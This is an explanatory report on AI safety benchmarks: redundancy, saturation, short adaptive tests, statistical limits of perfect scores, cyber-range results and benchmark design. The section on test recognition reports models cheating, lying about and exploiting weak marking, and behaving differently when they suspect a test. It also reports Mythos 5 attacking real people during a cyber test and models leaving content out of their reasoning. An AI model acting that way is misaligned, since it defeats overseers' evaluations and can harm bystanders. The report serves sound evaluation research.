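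| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Text-similarity model | 817 |
| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching | 520 |
| | Health-ORSC | Handling risky health requests | Phrase matching | 200 |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so either one accounts for about 79% of the variance in the other. Someone who already has HarmBench results would learn little about how models rank by running SORRY-Bench, and a suite that averages the two counts nearly the same behaviour twice. Training that improves one score would probably improve the other, so both benchmarks could approach saturation together. The study can't confirm this because it measured models at only one point in time.

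Scores on both benchmarks are negatively correlated with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that decline more harmful requests also tend to decline more harmless ones. If a suite averages all three scores, some of the differences between models cancel out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score made the combined score much easier to estimate from a few items. But the reversed score goes up when a model declines harmless requests, so it is a better measure of strictness and a worse measure of how well a model behaves.

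Some statistical criteria favoured three factors and others two, and the researchers regard only the finding of at least two as robust. The factors' names are also open to question, because the three groups in the table match the three broad kinds of judge. All four benchmarks in the strictness group used language models as judges, the truthfulness pair used smaller scoring models, and the contextual-harm pair used phrase matching.

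This could be a coincidence, but Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks scored in the same way tended to rank models similarly, and that sharing a scoring method had a stronger effect than testing the same concept. AdvBench, like HarmBench, mostly contains direct requests, so a shared scoring method may explain AdvBench's link with a health benchmark better than "contextual harm" does. Scoring all the stored responses with a single judge would help settle the question.

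Safety benchmarks in general are less redundant than the correlation of 0.89 suggests. When Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. Capability benchmarks overlap far more. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that the six tests on one popular leaderboard provide only about 1.7 independent signals. A suite of safety benchmarks can therefore provide more varied information than a capability suite of the same size, but its designers need to check the correlations instead of relying on the benchmarks' names.

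### Why ten items can replace hundreds

A benchmark with redundant items can be shortened drastically. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used *adaptive testing*, which starts with a rough estimate of a model's ability and gives the model the item that would be most informative at that level. After each response, a program updates the estimate and chooses the next item to match, so a model that keeps passing gets harder items and one that keeps failing gets easier ones.

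The researchers used three-quarters of the models to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination, then tried the short tests on the rest. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with 18–34% less error than ten random items. The short tests used 97–99% fewer items than the full benchmarks, and their model rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94.

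Much of this saving comes from redundancy among the items rather than from adaptive item selection. With 50 items, random selection estimated the scores at least as well as adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues found even greater redundancy in AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items covering 314 risk categories. Six adaptively chosen items reproduced its ranking of models with a correlation of 0.91, and 38 random items reached 0.93. A benchmark can evidently cover hundreds of topics and still rank models on very few distinct differences.

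Six items reproduce the ranking because models that are cautious about some risks tend to be cautious about others, but six items can't show how a model behaves in 314 categories. Short tests are designed to predict the score on the full benchmark, so they share all of its gaps. In the example with ten use cases, a few items would correctly predict that both models score 99% on the benchmark but wouldn't reveal the 20-point difference in overall use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that reproducing a benchmark's score doesn't establish how safely a model will behave in real use, and that later models may need different items.

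Adaptive testing also selects items by how well they separate models, not by how much harm a failure would cause. Suppose only one of 192 models responds to a test item with usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The item is nearly useless for ranking the other 191, so a short test would probably leave it out, even though most buyers would want to know about the failure.

Models with matching scores can still behave quite differently. The researchers found 41 pairs of models whose abilities were so close on every benchmark that a 40-item test could not separate them. The two models in each pair had different results on a median of 1,052 out of about 5,000 items. Some of these differences are noise, because a model can answer the same item differently on different days. When the researchers repeated the tests, a model's results typically changed on 2.8% of the Do-Not-Answer items and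 25% of the TruthfulQA items.

Short tests are more useful for detecting whether a particular model has changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models that they were being tested and should be extremely cautious, either throughout the test or only on certain items. They detected 94–97% of these runs by checking for unusual patterns of passes and failures and for shifts in estimated ability. A model trained to evade such checks might be harder to detect.

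### Benchmarks that break the pattern

If narrow coverage were the main cause of saturation, narrow benchmarks would usually be saturated and broad ones would usually not be. Existing safety benchmarks include examples of all four combinations:

| Benchmark | Coverage | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | Narrow: 100 blunt requests | Average pass rate above 0.9 |
| RefusalBench | Narrow: protein-design prompts | 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of prompts |
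| AnthropicRedTeam | Broad: attacks on many topics | 67 of 77 models above 0.95 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Broad: 314 risk categories | None of 82 models above 0.95 |

RefusalBench is probably the clearest case of a narrow test that still separates models, although some of the spread comes from developers' different policies on biology rather than from how well the models recognise danger. WMDP-Bio, a narrow set of multiple-choice biology questions, is a less clear case. Spagliardi and colleagues report that none of 29 models had a safety score above 0.95 on it, but a correct answer counts as unsafe, so a model that guessed among the four options would score about 0.75. The lack of scores above 0.95 therefore doesn't show that the benchmark can still separate the leading models.

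AnthropicRedTeam shows that a variety of topics doesn't prevent saturation. Its attacks date from 2022, when people were trying to get around much weaker models, and many are now easy to resist. AIR-Bench 2024 is newer and more detailed, so breadth may not be the reason its scores are lower.

The wider evidence also counts against breadth as a remedy. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found that neither multilingual scope nor varied templates alone slowed saturation. They suggest, though, that covering many abilities helped BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, to resist overfitting. However, they excluded BIG-Bench from their sample because it lacked suitable leaderboard data, so this observation about one benchmark does not come from their analysis.

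These cases are consistent with the idea that narrow coverage contributes to saturation only when the covered items are also easy, uniform or familiar to developers. They can't establish it, because the benchmarks also differ in age, difficulty, scoring and size.

### What a causal test would need

Akhtar and colleagues call for longitudinal and causal studies of saturation. A good study would vary coverage while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could write items for 20 use cases, mark them the same way and adjust them until each use case was about equally difficult for current models. They would then publish the items for ten use cases chosen at random, keep the other ten private and test new models from several developers every few months.

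If developers train for what benchmarks cover, scores should rise faster on published use cases than on private ones, whereas a general improvement in safety would raise both at about the same rate. Researchers testing this would have to write new test items for every round, because a company can record the prompts that testers send to its models. Training on the published cases might also improve behaviour on the private ones, which would make the effect of publication look smaller than it is.

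To measure the effect of uniform difficulty, researchers would need a separate comparison of benchmark versions that cover the same use cases but have different ranges of difficulty. Sun and colleagues' method for rewriting items to a chosen difficulty could help, but they tested it only on capability benchmarks. Measuring the effect of near-duplicates would be much quicker. Researchers could take existing results for individual items, draw samples of the same size from either a few groups of similar items or many, and compare how reliably each sample separates the leading models.

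## What a score near the limit does and does not show

Near-perfect scores can be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures what its designers claim, saturation means that models have "solved" the task. SimpleSafetyTests is a plausible example. A safe model should decline all 100 of its plainly harmful requests. If every leading model does, the benchmark can't rank them, but a buyer would still want to know that they all declined.

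A saturated benchmark can also serve as a minimum check on each new model and catch regressions (cases where a new version behaves worse than the old one). OpenAI uses regression tests to check that its model GPT-6 Astra resists the jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) that testers found in earlier rounds. A model should get a perfect score on such a test every time, and if it doesn't, a developer can read the failed response and look for the cause.

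A saturated test can catch serious regressions, but it needs more items to catch slight ones reliably. If an update made a model fail 5% of a certain kind of request, a test with 100 independent items of that kind would have a 99% chance of revealing at least one failure. The chance would fall to 63% if the model failed 1% of those requests, and to 10% if it failed 0.1%.

Saturation is a sign of success only if the benchmark is valid, and some saturated benchmarks are valid only for a narrower claim than their names suggest. As Golchin and Wetter showed by rewording prompts, a good score on AdvBench means that models decline openly criminal requests, not that they decline the same requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) gives fixed tests a similarly limited role. The company uses them to measure known risks, but also monitors models during training and deployment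 and stress-tests them with adversarial audits.

### How much a perfect score can rule out

Even on a valid test, a perfect score doesn't mean that a model never fails. If a model fails a share p of all requests of a certain kind, its chance of passing n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is then the solution of:

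(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Items passed with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per million similar requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 250 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But a company that receives millions of harmful requests can't treat 100 passes as evidence that failures will be rare.

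Small failure rates also matter because people can try again. If a model complies with a harmful request 0.5% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. A model that scores 99.9% would therefore be considerably safer against a persistent user than one that scores 99.5%, even though the scores are close.

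Detecting that difference takes a large test. The standard formula for the number of items that each model must answer is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two models' true scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. In every row of the following table, the weaker model fails five times as often as the stronger one:

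| True scores | Independent items needed per model |
|---|---|
| 99% and 95% | about 280 |
| 99.9% and 99.5% | about 2,900 |
| 99.99% and 99.95% | about 29,000 |

On a 2,900-item test, a model with a true score of 99.9% would fail about 3 items, and one with a true score of 99.5% would fail about 14 or 15. On a 100-item test, there is a 55% chance that both would get a perfect score. Each time both failure rates fall by a factor of ten, the test must be ten times longer to distinguish the models as reliably.

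Comparing the two models item by item doesn't help much at these failure rates. Even if the stronger model failed only on items that the weaker one also failed, a tester would need about 2,000 items to tell 99.9% from 99.5%.

The judge's accuracy matters more as scores rise. If a judge overlooks half of all unsafe responses, a perfect score on 100 items no longer rules out a failure rate of 6%. Judges can also mark safe responses as unsafe, which lowers the highest score a model can reliably reach, no matter how many items the test contains.

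### Why related items weaken these limits

The calculations so far assume that every item gives independent evidence, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts. Suppose that a test has 12,000 items in 120 groups of 100 variations, and that results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The test then provides about as much evidence as 390 independent items, by the formula for effective sample size. A perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 0.8%, compared with 0.025% if all the items were independent.

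A tester can't estimate the correlation from a perfect score, because identical results contain no information about which items tend to fail together. The tester has to use an estimate from models that did fail some items, or cautiously count each group as a single item. Counting the 120 groups this way raises the limit to 2.5%, a hundred times the 0.025% that the same score supports if every item is counted separately.

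Repeating items has a similar drawback. Running 100 prompts 120 times each also produces 12,000 results. A perfect score would be strong evidence that the model reliably declines those 100 prompts, but it would provide little more evidence about other requests than a single run would. None of these limits applies to kinds of request that the test leaves out.

### Weighting failures by real use

To estimate how many unsafe responses a model gives in real use, Yu and colleagues combine its failure rate with the frequency of each kind of request:

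calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all real queries that fall into the category. They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, taking refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and prevalence from WildChat. The last column of this table recalculates their results:

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published result | Recalculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
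| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻³ |

The published results for violence and sexual content do not match the formula. For violence, (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, or 150 unsafe responses per 100,000 queries. The published figure is 1,150 per 100,000, which can't be right because only 790 of those queries would concern violence. For sexual content, the formula gives about 900 per 100,000 instead of the published 120. Yu and colleagues may have swapped the two results, but the numbers would still not match exactly.

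The correction reverses the order of the two categories. In the published table, unsafe responses about violence are almost ten times as frequent as those about sexual content, but after recalculation, those about sexual content are about six times as frequent as those about violence. A developer who relied on the published table would work on the wrong category first. The paper's general point still holds, because the refusal rates differ by at most 17 percentage points while the corrected frequencies differ by a factor of about 800.

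The weighting assumes that the model refuses real requests about as often as it refuses test items in the same category, but AIR-Bench's prompts may be blunter or more extreme than what people write. It also assumes that the two datasets define each category in the same way. If WildChat's sexual content includes a lot of ordinary romantic fiction, many of the counted "failures" would be acceptable responses to acceptable requests.

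The prevalence figures must also match the model's actual users. People who ask a hospital's assistant about medication probably make different requests from the people in WildChat. The model can also affect prevalence, since a chatbot known for complying may attract more harmful requests.

The formula treats every unsafe response as equally bad. Yu and colleagues address severity separately, following safety engineering, where risk depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Frequency alone is a reasonable guide for common harms of similar severity, but it is dangerous to rely on for rare catastrophes. Requests for help with a nerve agent, for example, would have almost no weight because hardly anyone makes them.

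The weighted results are also imprecise because a small sample can miss rare failures. A perfect score on 100 prompts about sexual content does not rule out a 3% failure rate. If 5.93% of queries are about sexual content, that rate would produce about 180 unsafe responses per 100,000 queries. The same score on 100 self-harm prompts leaves open only about 1.5 per 100,000, because self-harm queries are much rarer. Equally tight limits on both would require about 120 times as many prompts about sexual content as about self-harm, though the greater severity of self-harm may justify a tighter limit there.

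Yu and colleagues recommend calling benchmark results "observed frequencies" rather than probabilities, and this is sensible advice for the weighted figures too. These figures are rough estimates of exposure and are most useful for finding large differences between categories.

### When a model recognises the test

A test score predicts real behaviour only if a model responds to test items as it would to the same situations in real use. This is harder to assume for the newest models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model follows its developer's intentions. A Chinese news report on the Institute's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning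 that the evaluators were reading it.

The 96% measures suspicion, not a change in behaviour, but an invented example shows how much suspicion could matter. Suppose that a model suspects a test on 96% of items and always behaves safely on those. On the other 4%, it fails one time in five. Its score would be:

1 − (0.04 × 0.20) = 99.2%

In the worst case, the model would fail 20% of the time if it never suspected a test in real use. A model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test would have a real failure rate of 0.8%, as its score suggests. Nobody can use the score alone to tell these two models apart.

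Testers could count only the cases in which the model gave no sign of suspicion, but this would leave few items. If those cases made up 4% of a 12,000-item test, 480 would remain, and passing all of them would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%. Those 480 items might also be unusual in other ways.

A model may also suspect it is being tested without writing this down. 凤凰网 describes two trends from the institute's research that make written reasoning a less complete record. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so it is unclear how often models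 omit such content in ordinary use.

Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of test awareness inside the model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% doesn't contradict the 96%, because the two figures come from different tests and measure different things. cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't know how far to adjust the scores.

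Direct experiments on this effect have produced mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, another configuration of the same model, on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

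Fable 5.2 also cheated only about a third as often as Opus 5.5, the next best model, across peralice's benchmark. But it did cheat on a coding task that had real flaws and was not set as a trap. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lied and exploited weak marking about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If that is right, the benchmark greatly overstated the improvement. The evidence is thin, though. peralice calls the work tentative, did it in a couple of days, and measured the effect of the added sentence on only one task.

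A larger comparison found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models misbehaved more often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged a test's purpose. For instance, an agent might ignore a warning if it mistakes the test for one of persistence.

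Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in a test made no significant difference to the scores, but telling them what the test measured raised the scores substantially if the description was correct and lowered them substantially if it was wrong. This may explain the drop that peralice observed, because the added sentence revealed that the task was a test and, in broad terms, that the test concerned the agent's behaviour.

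Recognizing a test can therefore raise or lower a model's score, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. A score is most likely to be inflated when the model can easily guess both that it is being tested and which response will earn a good mark. Simple refusal tests meet both conditions, but recognition probably matters less in them than in agent tests. The right answer to a blunt request for something harmful is obvious whether the request comes from a tester or a real user, whereas in an agent test, cheating or ignoring a restriction may help the model finish its task.

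Bad behaviour deserves attention even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason not to assume that the behaviour will be equally common in real use.

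### When dangerous-capability tests reach their limit

A low score on a dangerous-capability test can rule out some dangers. If a task is easier than a real attack, and a model fails it repeatedly even without its safeguards, evaluators have good reason to think the model couldn't carry out the attack. Evaluators can no longer make this argument once models pass the task.

Written biology tests are becoming less useful for reassuring evaluators, because they can do so only while models score badly. According to techUK, an industry association, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts models' knowledge of chemistry and biology well beyond PhD level. High scores rule out the argument that a model knows too little to help someone make a weapon, but they don't prove that it could help, since that also takes materials and practical skill. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1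 relied on expert reviewers as well as test scores.

Cybersecurity tests have reached their limits very quickly. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, whose team had dismissed the public cyber benchmarks as "totally saturated" by late 2025. Armadin sells a related service and so has an interest in the claim, but results from other evaluators support it.

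The AI Security Institute uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

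Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives more detail:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | none | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive had expected it to last much longer. It went from unsolved to fully solved between two consecutive models in the table. The two newest models can no longer be separated by counting successes, but they still differ in time and cost. Those differences affect how dangerous a model is, because more people can carry out an attack that is faster and cheaper.

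Zero Energy was more like a real network than the institute's earlier ranges because it had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start, both of which made the attack easier. The institute had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do without the safeguards that a member of the public would face.

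Because of these conditions, the result doesn't show that either model could break into a well-defended company whose staff are looking for intruders. Zero Energy can't rule that out either, because neither model failed a completed run. By the same reasoning as for perfect safety scores, twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% on this network. They add little certainty about other targets, because runs on one network are closely related, much like a hundred variations of one prompt.

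OpenAI had already faced this difficulty when it assessed GPT-6 Astra before release. Its highest risk level, Critical, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general instruction. OpenAI wrote that the model's preliminary results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" this level. That is a weaker claim than saying the model had reached Critical, but it is the strongest claim that passing a test can support when the test is easier than the dangerous task. The AI Security Institute later said that its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

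Evaluators learn more from tests on which the leading models still score below the maximum. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had saturated ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with a score of 100%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym. The older flaws may have been easier, or the model's training data may have included information about them. Either way, the 100% showed that the model had reached the original test's limit, not that it had mastered the skill.

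A score of 39% on a dangerous capability is not very reassuring. An attacker can try many targets and needs only one success, so the average success rate matters less than whether the model ever succeeds against an important target.

An outside evaluation also found a mixture of saturated and unsaturated results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates for three groups of short challenges:

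| Group of challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The gains of 6 and 15 points in the first two groups are the largest the tests could have recorded, so the real improvement may be larger. Scores on the evasion challenges had plenty of room to rise but barely changed, which shows that the same model can pass one kind of test completely and make little progress on another.

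Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy results, since that network was also hardened, but the two evaluators used different targets and may have set different standards for hardening. The head start and the absence of defenders may also have made Zero Energy easier. The failed attacks in Irregular's test are more useful evidence of the model's limits, because they show something it could not do under those conditions.

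## How designers widen coverage

Designers have to write new items to cover the kinds of request that a benchmark leaves out. They can't cover every kind, because the possible combinations of user, task, language and hazard soon outnumber the items that anyone could write and mark well.

### Building a grid

A designer can work in six steps:

1. State the intended uses.
2. Divide them into a grid of cells, each combining a use case, hazard category, user type, language and form of interaction.
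3. Decide how many items each cell needs, based on how often the situation occurs and how much harm a failure would do.
4. Write the items and try them out on models and human reviewers.
5. Drop items that add nothing.
6. Report results by cell, or at least by groups of cells.

Suppose a hospital plans to use an assistant for five tasks: checking doses, summarising notes, answering patients' questions, drafting letters and booking appointments. One cell in the grid of test cases might cover nurses who ask about doses in Hindi over several messages, with dangerous medical advice as the hazard. The grid needs to separate single-message from multi-message interactions because a model's vulnerability can differ between them. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models in *Proprietary Problems* and found that the success rates of single-message and multi-message attacks differed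 by more than 15 percentage points for eight of them. Multi-message attacks succeeded more often on some of those eight models and less often on others.

The number of cells is the product of the number of options. This table shows what happens to a budget of 12,000 items as the designer adds each part of the grid. The last column gives the highest failure rate that a perfect score in one cell leaves open, by the same calculation as for whole tests:

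| Added to the grid | Options | Total cells | Items per cell | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard category | 12 | 12 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| User type | 3 | 36 | 333 | 0.9% |
| Language | 4 | 144 | 83 | 3.5% |
| Form of interaction | 2 | 288 | 42 | 6.9% |
| Use case | 5 | 1,440 | 8 | 31% |

With the full grid, a model could pass every item in a cell and still fail nearly a third of requests of that kind in practice. Putting 100 items in each cell would require 144,000 in total.

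The designer can drop cells that make no sense, such as those that combine booking appointments with chemical weapons. The designer can also spread the items evenly and analyse groups of cells together. The same 12,000 items include 3,000 in each language and 250 for each pairing of a hazard with a language, which is enough to show that a model handles self-harm much worse in Hindi than in English. A failure confined to one cell is much harder to see, because failing four of the cell's eight items lowers a model's overall score by only 0.03 percentage points.

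Cells that matter more should therefore get more items. One method is to multiply the frequency of each situation by a severity score. Here is an invented example with four cells and 1,000 items:

| Cell | Share of use | Severity | Items by frequency alone | Items by frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse checks a dose in English | 70% | 10 | 700 | 769 |
| Staff member drafts a letter | 20% | 1 | 200 | 22 |
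| Nurse checks a dose in Hindi | 9% | 10 | 90 | 99 |
| Patient in a mental-health crisis | 1% | 100 | 10 | 110 |

Severity scores are judgements, and the allocation of items is sensitive to them. Raising the score for a crisis from 100 to 1,000 would give that cell 552 of the 1,000 items. A designer should publish the scores and set a minimum number of items for every cell.

### How MLCommons filled its grid

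MLCommons, a consortium of researchers and engineers from companies and universities, has built two versions of a safety benchmark. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) limited the first version to a single use case, in which an adult in Western Europe or North America chats in English with a general-purpose assistant. They warned that good results would not automatically extend to more specific uses, such as therapy or financial advice.

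Version 0.5 of the MLCommons AI Safety Benchmark defines 13 hazard categories and includes test items for seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. It also defines three types of user: a typical user who means no harm, a malicious user who wants to hurt others, and a vulnerable user at risk of self-harm. None of them knows any tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The benchmark covers only 14 of the 21 possible combinations of hazard and user. The vulnerable user, for instance, appears only under suicide and self-harm.

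To fill these cells, experts wrote 725 sentence fragments and inserted them into 32 templates. The fragment "run an online scam" could become a request for instructions, a statement of intent or a request for approval. This produced 43,090 items, spread very unevenly across the cells. Only 1,090 are for the vulnerable user, while 26,530 (62%) are the malicious user's hate prompts, because the templates for that cell also inserted the names of many social groups.

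The hate cell has 24 times as many prompts as the vulnerable user's self-harm cell, but it may provide only about 1.3 times as much information because so many of its prompts share a fragment. Its prompts come from 65 fragments, or about 408 prompts per fragment, while the self-harm cell's come from 55 fragments, or about 20 per fragment. If results for prompts with the same fragment have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for effective sample size gives about 215 independent items for the hate cell and about 164 for the self-harm cell.

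LlamaGuard, the model that judged the responses, was not accurate enough for this task. It flagged 4.8% of about 560,000 responses as unsafe. Human annotators reviewed 660 flagged and 660 unflagged responses, and found that 54% of the flagged ones and 13% of the unflagged ones were unsafe. Vidgen and colleagues estimate LlamaGuard's accuracy on the full set at 85.6%, although their figures give 85.1%. By the same figures, marking every response as safe would be 84.7% accurate.

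If the human reviewers' results held for the full set, LlamaGuard would have missed about five of every six unsafe responses. The true rate is probably lower, because the review sample included more responses from the less safe models. But the researchers graded the other models against a reference model with a published failure rate of only 1.2%, so even a much lower miss rate would distort the grades. The researchers kept the tested models anonymous and said nobody should use this version to assess safety.

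The next version was for real use. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe its design, which differs from the first in several ways:

| | Version 0.5 | AILuminate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories tested | 7 | 12 |
| Types of user | Typical, malicious, vulnerable | Malicious or vulnerable, either naive or with basic knowledge of AI safeguards |
| Items | 43,090 | 24,000, in two sets of 12,000 |
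| Items per hazard | 1,810 to 27,250 | 1,000 in each set |
| Language | English | US English |
| Form of interaction | Single message | Single message |
| Judge | One model | Several models combined |
| Over-refusal | Not scored | Not scored |

MLCommons added privacy, intellectual property, defamation, sexual content and specialised advice (health, finance, law and elections) to the hazards in the first version of its benchmark. Developers can practise on one of the two prompt sets, and MLCommons keeps the other confidential for grading. Each hazard now has the same number of prompts, which is a clear improvement on the first version, but it means MLCommons did not weight hazards by frequency or severity.

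AILuminate widened its range of users by adding people who try a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher, but it dropped the typical user who means no harm. It also leaves out expert attackers, who would succeed considerably more often. In a pilot study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automated improvement.

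Three suppliers wrote the prompts, and 15 volunteers checked whether they were realistic. Each volunteer looked at 30 to 50 prompts, spread across English and three languages planned for later. That makes at most 750 checks, or about eight for each combination of hazard, user type and language. This many checks could detect a supplier whose prompts were generally poor, but not a problem limited to one combination.

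MLCommons planned later versions in French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese. It allowed its main suppliers to use machine translation with human revision. This approach can miss harms specific to a country, so MLCommons also commissioned the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers. Other pilots covered gender stereotypes and models that create or interpret images.

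### Pairing harmful and harmless requests

Barring marking errors, a model that refused everything would earn AILuminate's top grade, because only unsafe responses count against it. Vidgen and colleagues had 5,040 harmless prompts from their typical user that could have identified such a model, but they lacked the resources to judge whether its refusals were justified.

Designers can close this loophole by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, they might pair a request for help poisoning a relative with a question about which household products are poisonous to children. A model can do well on both only if it can tell the harmful request from the harmless one.

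*FORTRESS* (2025) applies this method to 500 expert-written prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. Each prompt has a harmless version and its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions for the judge. These are the results for four of the models, where lower is better in both columns:

| Model | Average risk score (out of 100) | Over-refusal score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
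| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.06 |

The two columns rank these models in opposite orders, so a benchmark with only harmful prompts would favor Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its caution without measuring its over-refusal. The trade-off is very uneven. Compared with Claude, o1 scored about 8 points higher on risk but almost 17 points lower on over-refusal.

To combine the two results into a single score, a designer has to decide how much each matters. The simplest formula is:

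score = w × R + (1 − w) × C

Here R is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, C is the share of harmless requests that it answers, and w is the weight on refusals. A model that refuses everything has an R of 100% and a C of 0%, so its score equals w. With equal weights, it scores 50%. With a w of 0.7, it scores 70%, about the same as a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. A heavy weight on refusals therefore restores part of the reward for refusing everything. Scoring harmful and harmless requests in pairs avoids this, because a model passes only if it handles both requests correctly. Refusing everything then scores zero, as does answering everything.

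Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* on 1 December 2026. The index combines versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with AA-Safety-Adversarial, the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted mean that counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, with more weight on refusals because of how serious the harms are.

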